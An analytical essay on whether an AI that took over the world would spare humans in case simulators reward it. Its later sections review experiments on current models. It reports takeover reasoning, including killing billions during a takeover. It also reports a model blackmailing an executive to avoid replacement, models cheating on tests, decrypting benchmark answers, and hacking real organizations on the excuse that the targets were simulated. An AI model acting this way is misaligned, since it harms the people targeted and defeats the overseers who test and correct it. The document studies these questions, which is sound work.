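Soares rejected a plan to persuade an AI to hand over half of the reachable universe, in which humans would use part of that half to run simulations that reward AIs for doing so. If the AI refuses, it turns the whole reachable universe into paperclips and scores 1. If it agrees, it keeps 0.5 and humans give it perhaps another 0.01 through the simulations. It refuses because agreeing would bring its score to only 0.51.

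Transferring more doesn't help, because an AI that hands over a share s can get back at most s. It ends up with no more than it started with, however many simulations the humans run.

Matolcsi accepts this. In his scheme, the people who reward the AI live in worlds where humans kept control of AI, and they use resources that the AI could never have taken. Whether they can offer enough depends on how common those worlds are.

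### How common the successful worlds are

Soares thinks humanity will either succeed in controlling AI in almost every branch of history that splits off from now or fail in almost every one, even though someone can reasonably put the chance of success at 20 percent. Similarly, a student waiting for an exam result may think she has an even chance of having passed, but because the examiner marked her paper last week, she gets the same result in nearly every branch that splits off today.

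If almost all branches fail, the survivors may owe their success to a long run of quantum luck. If success takes 75 coincidences, each with even odds, then about 2⁷⁵, or 4 × 10²², branches fail for every one that succeeds. Ord's figure of 20 billion galaxies, with a hundred billion planets in each, gives 2 × 10²¹ planets. If the survivors gave away all of them, each victorious AI would get about a twentieth of a planet. Soares later explained that 75 was roughly the number at which survivors could no longer give a star for each failed world, and that he had never meant it as an estimate.

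Matolcsi would start the count from civilizations roughly like ours, perhaps by going back 200 years, and sees no reason to start it from the present. The civilizations that run the simulations only have to be similar enough to ours that his writing down the proposal is evidence that someone in them would think of it too. Most civilizations that succeed will have been unsure of success beforehand, so they will have had the same reason to hedge.

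Soares agreed that going back fifty years makes a large difference, since 75 quantum events could change who is born. But he had already argued that more distant survivors have far more failed worlds to rescue.

Matolcsi and Greenblatt thought such low odds were hard to reconcile with Soares's choice to spend his career trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. Greenblatt supposed that if Soares had never been born, the chance of an AI takeover would be one in ten billion higher. Quantum accidents decide which children are conceived, so they could produce other people as useful as he is. A single such accident would then change the outcome in about one branch in ten billion, which is far more than one in 2⁷⁵. Over a shorter period, accidents of weather or illness might give him an extra week of work, which would lower the chance of a takeover by about one in ten trillion. Matolcsi said that if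 even this estimate was too high, Soares would do more good by buying malaria nets.

Soares replied that people have reason to act even in a deterministic world if they don't know how it will turn out, and that he works for the sake of the worlds where his choices matter. Greenblatt's figure is also an average, which might combine worlds where one more researcher helps a lot with worlds where no researcher could help, and he admitted his argument was messy on this point. Still, the argument makes odds like one in 2⁷⁵ look extreme for any split more than a few years back.

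One in ten billion would still be a poor rate of exchange, as Greenblatt also noted. The table shows what successful civilizations could offer each victorious AI if they used one ten-millionth of their resources, the share Matolcsi proposed. The last column shows how long a delay that offer would make up for, using Ord's figure for galaxies lost each year.

| Share of worlds that succeed | Planets for each victorious AI | Delay this would cover |
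|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 200 trillion | 500 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 billion | 6 months |
| 1 in 10 billion | 20,000 | 1.6 seconds |
| 1 in 2⁷⁵ | 5 billionths of one | None |

If the AI gives up only a planet, the survivors can compensate it even if success is extremely rare. If it gives up a year, a one-in-a-thousand success rate is too low for them to compensate it unless they set aside more resources.

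Matolcsi suggested two ways to make low odds matter less. The simulators could simulate civilizations even less competent than ours, so that an AI in one would suspect that more capable people were running a simulation. They could also make the simulated universe much smaller than their own, so that the AI would expect them to have far more resources. Greenblatt doubted that the smaller universe would fool an AI that reasoned well, since it would weigh the worlds involved and expect a correspondingly larger reward.

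### Choosing which AI to pay

Survivors can't look into the failed worlds, so they must guess which AIs took over there. One commenter objected that if it takes 100 bits to describe an AI's goals, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible AIs, and no universe has enough planets to reward them all. Matolcsi answered that survivors in different branches can each pick an AI to reward at random. If there are K equally likely kinds of AI, each kind takes over in 1/K of the failed worlds and is rewarded in 1/K of the successful ones, so K cancels out.

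Soares thought the guesses would be much worse than random picks from a correct list. He compared making them to guessing the positions of gas particles that started in one corner of a box and have since spread out. It's easy to describe an arrangement that looks right, but if you ran time backwards from it, the particles would almost never return to the corner. Similarly, most civilizations that look plausible to a simulator would never arise from the Big Bang. A real AI could then be confident that simulators hadn't invented it.

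Matolcsi replied that the AI, like the simulators, doesn't know which histories are real, so it can't work out whether it is simulated from the strength of gravity or the name of the person who built it. Suppose evolved species keep control of AI in half of all branches and run two simulations each time. For every AI that really takes over, there are then two simulated ones, so an AI that knows only this should put its chance of being simulated at two thirds.

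Neither convinced the other, so Matolcsi proposed a 100-dollar bet, with judges to decide who was right. While they were drafting the terms in private, Soares conceded that simulators don't have to invent a history, because they could wait until a real alien species in their territory was about to launch a hostile AI and use that species' history. He called part of his earlier argument "straightforwardly incorrect". Another commenter thought he had conceded too much, and Soares agreed that in practice it might be very hard to fool a superintelligence with such a simulation.

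Soares also concluded from the example that simulators who find a real AI that has conquered its makers do not need to disguise themselves. They can offer the AI a star in exchange for the species that made it, much as he had imagined aliens buying stored human minds. He thinks this makes it easier to see who would be buying and why. Some buyers would hope that others would do the same for them, but others would want humans for purposes that humans might not like.

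### An insurance pool for civilizations

If humans in nearby branches are too few to help, more distant species might. Greenblatt imagined three inhabited planets, each with an even chance of losing control to its AI. The inhabitants agree that any planet that keeps control will give up to a thousandth of its resources to the AIs elsewhere in exchange for sparing their makers. If the risks are independent, the agreement raises each species' chance of survival from 50 percent to 87.5 percent, because a species then dies only if all three planets lose control.

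Soares answered that nobody sells cancer insurance to a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. Similarly, a competent civilization can identify reckless applicants and decline to cover them. Reckless civilizations might still receive charity, but that would depend on how kind the competent ones were.

Greenblatt replied that a child of ten, who doesn't yet know whether she will smoke, would want to join. An updateless agent keeps to the agreement it would have made at that stage, just as it pays up after losing a coin toss. But a civilization's competence resembles the quality of its own reasoning more than a coin toss, and Soares doubted that anyone could set that aside while deciding whether to join. He compared the offer to a contract that becomes void if you read the fine print. A third commenter, James Faville, noted that the AI a successful civilization built would be the one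 to fulfill the agreement, and its reasoning needn't reflect how competent its makers were. He guessed that some insurance of this kind had a 30 percent chance of saving humans if they lost control and nothing that took fewer resources saved them.

The pool also fails if all its members fail to control AI. Greenblatt thought that even if the problem turned out to be unusually hard, more than one in a thousand of the civilizations that look about as competent as ours would solve it, which would be enough to rescue the rest. Soares thought a much wiser species might be able to solve it while none of these civilizations could. In May 2025 somebody asked on LessWrong whether civilizations should choose between safety plans at random, if one survivor can rescue the others. Choosing by a quantum coin toss would ensure that different branches tried different plans, but it wouldn't help if none of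 the plans worked.

Even if the survivors' pool held enough resources to reward the AI, they might not use it that way. Soares suggested that survivors could recreate the dead in simulations, which might be simpler than finding out what each AI wants and delivering it. Habryka also wasn't sure that he would use his resources to prevent extinction elsewhere when he could recreate the Earth in his own universe. Recreating the dead might satisfy the survivors, but the AI would get nothing for sparing anyone and so would have no reason to do it.

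### Rival simulators

Lucius Bushnaq, an AI researcher, pointed out that the AI can run simulations too. Suppose humans win in one world in a thousand and run a million simulations each time. In each of the other worlds, the winning AI could run 100,000 simulations in which young AIs pursue their goals without interference. A young AI would then be about 99 percent confident that no human simulators were watching.

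Running the simulations would take relatively few resources, but Matolcsi answered that the AI would also have to offer its younger copies more than humanity could. A paperclip maker would struggle to do this because it already turns everything it owns into paperclips. Any it promised to a ruthless younger copy would come out of the same stock, so the total would not rise. But an AI that wants only to survive could conquer the universe, simulate its own youth many times, and let every copy live. Matolcsi admitted that he didn't know how to reason about this strategy. He still expected such an AI to leave humans alone, because doing so takes few resources and improves its chances of survival if humans are the simulators.

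Bushnaq himself doubted that there would be an arms race. He expected something like an ordinary negotiation, in which a party with probability p of winning a fight over a pie gets roughly a fraction p of it. Humanity's slice might keep it going for a billion years or for an hour, and he saw no reason to expect one rather than the other.

Other simulators might want something else. Soares asked why they would reward an AI for being nice to humans and not for achieving its own goals efficiently, or for making corkscrews. Another victorious AI might offer two planets of paperclips in return for one planet of staples. Matolcsi thinks that an AI wondering who would simulate Earth just before a takeover would think first of humanity's descendants, because they have at least as much reason to be interested as any unaligned AI. He also expects them to offer more than others would for the Earth,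 since few others have anything here that they want to protect. He conceded that an AI might find so many possible simulators that it gave up on pleasing any of them.

The commenter TsviBT applied the same reasoning to animals. If an AI should be kind to humans in case humanity's descendants are its simulators, then people should be kind to crows, whose descendants might have built a superintelligence in some other history. Mammals and reptiles of 50 million years ago had even more time to produce such descendants. Buck Shlegeris, head of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thought people should think about what a crow superintelligence would want when they later consider running the simulations. Matolcsi agreed that the argument gives a little extra reason to treat animals well. But some of the people who might run his simulations would remember being afraid of AI, whereas no crow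 ever feared losing a war with primates and resolved to reward those who showed mercy.

### Whether the survivors would pay

Soares doubted that successful humans would pay, partly because he guessed that one big universe is more than twice as much fun as two small ones. Matolcsi answered that not everyone would have to agree to pay. If the eight billion people alive today divided the reachable universe equally, 80 of them would together own a hundred-millionth of it, which was his bound on what an AI loses by a year's delay. He would want more than 80 people, to leave a margin and to allow for worlds that fail. He was also annoyed that Soares and Yudkowsky warn people that AI will probably kill their children, yet seemed unwilling to commit a billionth of humanity's future resources to making that less likely.

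Shlegeris advised against promising anything more than to think the argument over carefully once the danger from AI had passed, because trade with unseen parties might carry dangers, such as blackmail, that nobody yet understands. Wei Dai doubted that people could make a binding promise at all, since nothing they do today would constrain them later. He compared it to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, which the child ignores as an adult. Matolcsi thought an adult might well honour the vow if it covered only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. Dai replied that small sums seem trivial to rich people because their money has diminishing returns, whereas future people who wanted as much happiness in the universe as possible would care about every planet they gave up.

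Turchin replied that an AI unable to predict what the survivors would do might put the chance that they would keep their promise at 50 percent and still accept the offer. That's reasonable for an AI with linear goals, because doubling the offer makes up for that risk.

DiGiovanni's comments suggest another reason why survivors might not keep their promise. He cares only about what is real, and if there is only one real history, the doomed worlds could have happened but didn't. He compared the survivors to Parfit's hitchhiker after the hitchhiker has safely reached town. Dai found it odd that someone with this view would ever want to bind a later self who knew more. But Dai added that he no longer fully endorses updateless decision theory, under which the survivors should keep their promise.

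Greenblatt thought a promise would matter only in special circumstances, because survivors who cared about other worlds would reward the AI without one. The takeover and the period just after it could be an important exception, because the AI then has most to lose by sparing humans and may not yet be clever enough to predict what distant survivors will do. Survivors who know that their decision could not have influenced the AI have no reason to reward it. A binding promise made in advance might be the only way around this, so Dai's objection is strongest in the case where a promise would be most useful.

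After the discussion, Matolcsi softened his promise. He said that if humans win and he lives to see it, he will remember how frightening the earlier period was and will support the scheme unless somebody has found a new reason against it.

Some AIs might want things that no decent survivor would provide. An AI trained on human writing could have strong preferences about what happens to people, and letting it act on those preferences on ten planets could be an atrocity. Or it might want something done to the particular humans in its own world, and planets elsewhere wouldn't satisfy that preference. Matolcsi would look for a substitute that both sides could accept, but he concedes that sometimes there won't be one, and an AI that foresaw this would gain nothing by sparing humans.

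### Disbelief and the violence of a takeover

An AI might also dismiss the whole idea. Many people who are shrewd about politics and deception would never give up anything real for the sake of hypothetical simulators. Matolcsi guesses that an AI with this attitude would struggle to carry out a complicated takeover, but he still counts the attitude among the ways his hope could fail. A commenter worried instead that an AI open to such arguments would believe anyone with a similar story and lose everything before it could take over. Responding to a related complaint, Greenblatt argued that the scheme is a trade that leaves the AI with more in expectation. That argument helps only if the AI can tell a genuine offer from an invented one.

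An AI that fully believed the promise might still kill billions of people. Under Matolcsi's terms, killing half of humanity during the takeover would reduce its reward from ten planets to five. But if the AI is in base reality, raising its chance of victory by one in a trillion is worth two billion planets. It would therefore attack the United States if that made victory even slightly more likely, though it would have no reason to bomb a country that posed no threat. Matolcsi agrees with Christiano that an AI takeover has roughly a 50 percent chance of killing billions.

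### What each conclusion requires

The two sides still differ about several quantities.

| Quantity | Matolcsi and Greenblatt | Their critics |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds that succeed and could pay | Enough, counting civilizations broadly like ours or insured alongside us | Very few close to ours, and the distant ones have too many others to rescue |
| What the AI gives up | At most about a hundred-millionth of its resources for each year's delay | More, since living humans might build a rival AI |
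| Survivors' willingness to pay | A small minority is enough | Nobody can bind them, and they may prefer other uses |
| Rival offers | Few bidders want the Earth as much | Many, from AIs and aliens |
| The AI's response | Most goals favour accepting | It may ignore simulators, or see through them |

To conclude that the promise would probably save people, one has to take the hopeful side of every row. Matolcsi makes a weaker claim, that the argument is a strong case against putting the chance that AI kills literally everyone above 80 percent. That requires all five conditions to hold together only about 20 percent of the time, as they would if they were independent and each 73 percent likely. Greenblatt's 2025 estimate of 75 percent is higher partly because he assumes the last two rows hold.

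Soares's case for pessimism requires only one row to go badly wrong. The first and fourth rows remained in dispute after his concession about simulated histories, and he still tells people who ask what to expect after an intelligence explosion to expect oblivion. If they insist on another answer, he tells them to expect something strange, such as aliens buying a copy of their minds.

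## What present AI systems do when they reason about tests, simulations and cooperation

Soares and Matolcsi could only guess how an AI would respond to talk of simulators. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude, now provide some evidence, because developers constantly test them and the models often notice they are being tested. It bears on whether a machine would treat its own choice as a sign of how others choose, whether it would care what cosmic superiors want, and whether it would behave better if it suspected a test.

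### Decision theory and games between similar models

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about problems like Newcomb's and put them to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other developers. The set tested ability with questions whose answers decision theorists agree on, and attitude with questions that causal and evidential theorists would answer differently. Attitudes varied considerably between models, but models that did better on the ability questions leaned more toward evidential decision theory.

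This gives the superrational argument a little support, because a machine that followed causal decision theory would reject it. But models learn from human writing, which includes decades of argument about Newcomb's problem, so a model that picks the evidential answer may be repeating what it has read. Quiz answers also don't establish what a model would do if it had something to lose.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate. It measures similarity partly by how often two models give the same answers to Newcomb-like questions. One question is about a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy that moves second without seeing the first move. Another is about whether Alice should wear a sleep mask before playing Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

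A score like this can exaggerate how alike two models are, because two models answering at random would agree on about 34 percent of the questions. If two models shared a view on 55 percent of the questions and answered the rest independently, they would agree on about 70 percent. That is close to the 71 percent chance of matching at which a player who follows evidential decision theory cooperates under the payoffs used earlier. However, agreement on a quiz is only indirect evidence that two models will make the same move.

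It is doubtful that this kind of cooperation would help humans. In such a game, a model helps the party it resembles. The argument for mercy requires a machine to help humans, even though it may not resemble them at all, because it resembles a superior that may decide the machine's fate. A machine that had only learned to favour its own kind would cooperate with other AIs and have no reason to spare people. Researchers could distinguish the two motives by putting models on Oesterheld's donation ladder and varying how closely each one resembles the player above it and the player below it.

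### What models say about cosmic norms

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than humans at working out what the cosmic host wants. The critic who asked how cosmic norms could form has tested selected models on the issues Bostrom raises, to see how far a constitution (a written statement of principles) could steer their answers. In the early results, each family of models had its own characteristic views. The models also kept returning to human-centred answers, and the constitutions did not easily change this.

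These results are poor evidence for Bostrom's mechanism. If models were discovering norms that hold across the universe, those from different developers should give increasingly similar answers. Differences between model families suggest that the answers come from training. A model trained to favour humans might well spare them, but not because of the cosmic host's norms. If a later model lost that preference, these results give no reason to think that reflecting on cosmic norms would restore it.

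### How often models suspect a test

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on abilities and risks, with each major model. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, includes a measure of whether the model treats a situation as a test, even if it doesn't say so. An investigator reviewed transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, using tools that read its internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test appeared to influence a definite choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), reports that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5, all earlier models.

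What models say is a less reliable guide to whether they suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings about Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30 percent more comments about being tested than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed most of the rise to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model phrased them. Anthropic also found, using its tools, that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts. That figure comes from a different method and isn't comparable with the 43 percent. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model did not always say so when it was aware of being evaluated.

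Models other than Anthropic's can also distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with public weights. In all six, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could separate test prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Present AI models readily consider that their surroundings may be artificial and that someone may be examining them. Nelson and Turchin could only hope that AI systems would do this. The models have good reason to do so, since they encounter many artificial situations during training and testing. A superintelligence that had just taken over the world would have to judge whether it was in a much less familiar kind of simulation.

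### Whether suspicion improves conduct

According to cheema, the card for Mythos 5.2 hardly estimates how awareness of a test changes the model's behaviour, or even whether the behaviour gets better or worse. Earlier experiments suggest that it often gets better. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 an opportunity to blackmail a fictional executive who was about to replace it, and asked it to consider first whether the situation was real. The model chose blackmail in 55 percent of runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7 percent of runs where it concluded that it was being evaluated.

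The model formed its own belief about whether it was being tested in that experiment, so some other difference between the runs might explain the gap. Anthropic later used a more direct method on Claude Mythos Preview, suppressing the internal activity that represents being tested, and the model behaved slightly worse. The same treatment increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than it had in earlier models.

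In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the researcher peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of Mythos 5.2, a honeypot task, meaning one with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it.

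These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work, but they illustrate how a model's suspicion that it is being tested can spoil the test. Fable 5.1 was more than seven times as likely to cheat as Fable 5.2 when the test was announced, but less than twice as likely when it was not. Fable 5.2 did cheat on a flawed task that was not set as a trap, and peralice concluded that it lied and exploited weak grading about as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 seems to have shown the most restraint where the trap was easiest to recognize.

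A model can also respond to a suspected test by cheating on it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, while searching the web for obscure facts, recognized which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. The test measured success at finding information, so a model aiming for a high score had a reason to cheat. This is a small example of the many-gods objection, because belief in an examiner improves conduct only if it includes the belief that conduct is being graded.

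### Thinking that nobody real is affected

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic analysed four incidents in which models acted recklessly in settings they had reason to think were artificial. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told they had no internet access. A misconfiguration gave them access, and they broke into the systems of real organizations. Anthropic at first said the models did this because they believed their targets were part of a simulation, but later decided it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

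The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic showed the evidence the model had received, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of it, which judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the original exercise, the model had clearly identified such signs in about 1 percent of its steps. An internal research model involved in another incident had a milder form of the same bias. While debating whether the internet was real, it judged 31 percent of the evidence to be signs that it was, compared with 66 percent for a fresh copy.

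Mythos 5's stated belief that its surroundings weren't real looks partly like an excuse. When Anthropic replayed one decision with stronger signs that they were real, the share of replays in which the model said they might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but the model went ahead roughly as often as before. Telling it outright that the target was real stopped it from continuing by the same route, although in 22 percent of replays it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It was also more candid when it thought nobody was reading, admitting possible harm in 27 percent of its answers to questions that Anthropic presented as private notes and in 13 percent otherwise.

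For the research model, belief about whether the environment was real seems to have mattered much more. The model had eventually recognized the name of a real company and stopped. Anthropic replayed that moment with different sentences inserted into the model's reasoning. The model backed off in 14 percent of replays with a neutral sentence, in none with a sentence saying that the environment was simulated, and in all with a sentence saying that it was real.

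Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise and ran other models through it. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model said that something about the situation was fake. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the computer systems were real but concluded that the people were bots or actors. The models were right to doubt their surroundings, so the results may overstate how often they would do harm in the real world.

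A separate incident occurred in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5 and deliberately allowed it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, institute researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

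### The difference between feeling judged and thinking the world unreal

In the blackmail experiment, a model that decided its surroundings were artificial became more restrained. In the hacking exercises, models that reached the same conclusion were reckless. The most likely explanation is that the models had different ideas of what an examiner wanted. A story about an office and a vulnerable executive looks like a test of character. The organizers of a hacking exercise want the model to break in, and doing so harms nobody if the targets are part of the exercise.

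A model that suspects it is in a simulation may therefore show restraint because it thinks someone is watching and will judge it, or lose restraint because it thinks nobody real will suffer. In another of the four incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the organizers had included the company in the exercise. This shows that an overseer's wishes can matter even when the victims are plainly real. Anthropic replayed the model's decision, adding different pieces of information.

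| What Anthropic added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real target |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the target's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a prohibition from the operator stopped the model completely. After the notice on the target's system, most of the model's remaining actions only read information.

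An AI that had read Matolcsi's proposal would have reason to think it was being judged, because his simulators would announce that they reward mercy. It would also have better grounds than Mythos 5 had for suspecting that the people in front of it were not really in danger, because the simulators would prefer to fill their worlds with actors or people who feel nothing, to avoid creating beings who suffer.

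Whether this suspicion is dangerous depends on what the AI wants. Let g be what it gains by harming humans, and v the value it places on not harming real ones. Let q be its credence that it is in a simulation where the people feel nothing, and R the reward it expects there for sparing them. Suppose first that it wants something that counts just as much inside a simulation, such as finishing a task or getting a high score. It then does better by sparing humans when

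(1 − q)v + qR > g

If v is 2, g is 1 and the AI expects no reward for sparing humans, it spares them only while q, its probability that it is simulated, is below one half. Persuading it that it is probably simulated would therefore lead it to stop sparing them. If it expects a reward greater than 1, it spares them at any q.

A paperclip maker is different, because paperclips in a simulation are presumably worth no more to it than simulated people are. Its condition is

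(1 − q)v + qR > (1 − q)g

Without a reward for mercy, the doubt about reality cancels out, and any reward makes mercy more attractive. If the machine has no affection for humans, v is zero, so the thought that they are unreal can't reduce its concern for them.

The proposal is therefore safest with the machine it was mainly designed for. It is riskier with an AI that cares somewhat about people and cares about its task even inside a simulation, as present models seem to. Such an AI might accept that it is simulated without believing in the planets. Habdank's plan to teach AI systems that reality is a simulation carries the same risk, unless they believe in a judge at least as strongly as they believe that the world is unreal.

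### From present models to a superintelligence

Training can change these habits within a few months. Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in the simulated exercise far less often than Mythos 5, and Anthropic also found much less biased reasoning in it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being evaluated. If awareness is the cause, the improvement might disappear in a machine that was sure nobody could judge it.

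Present models also work on tasks that people give them, and in Anthropic's four incidents they never pursued a goal beyond the exercise. The superintelligence in these arguments has its own goals and has already overpowered its makers. It would weigh evidence about simulators far better than Mythos 5 weighed evidence about the internet. If it calculated the expected value of sparing humans, as Nelson and Matolcsi imagine, we could learn little about its choice from the quirks of present models.

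The incidents show that an AI able to read the evidence correctly can still misread it when the correct reading would interrupt its work. They also show that a warning can quickly lose its effect. A reminder of which systems were in bounds stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 percent when the model had taken three more steps. Matolcsi's post would be one document among billions that an AI had read long before its takeover.

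If a superintelligence kept this bias, uncertainty about whether simulators exist might not restrain it, even if the promised reward was large enough. If it were asked to give up resources, it could conclude that it was in base reality, where no one would reward it. It could also conclude that people were simulated when it needed an excuse for harming them.
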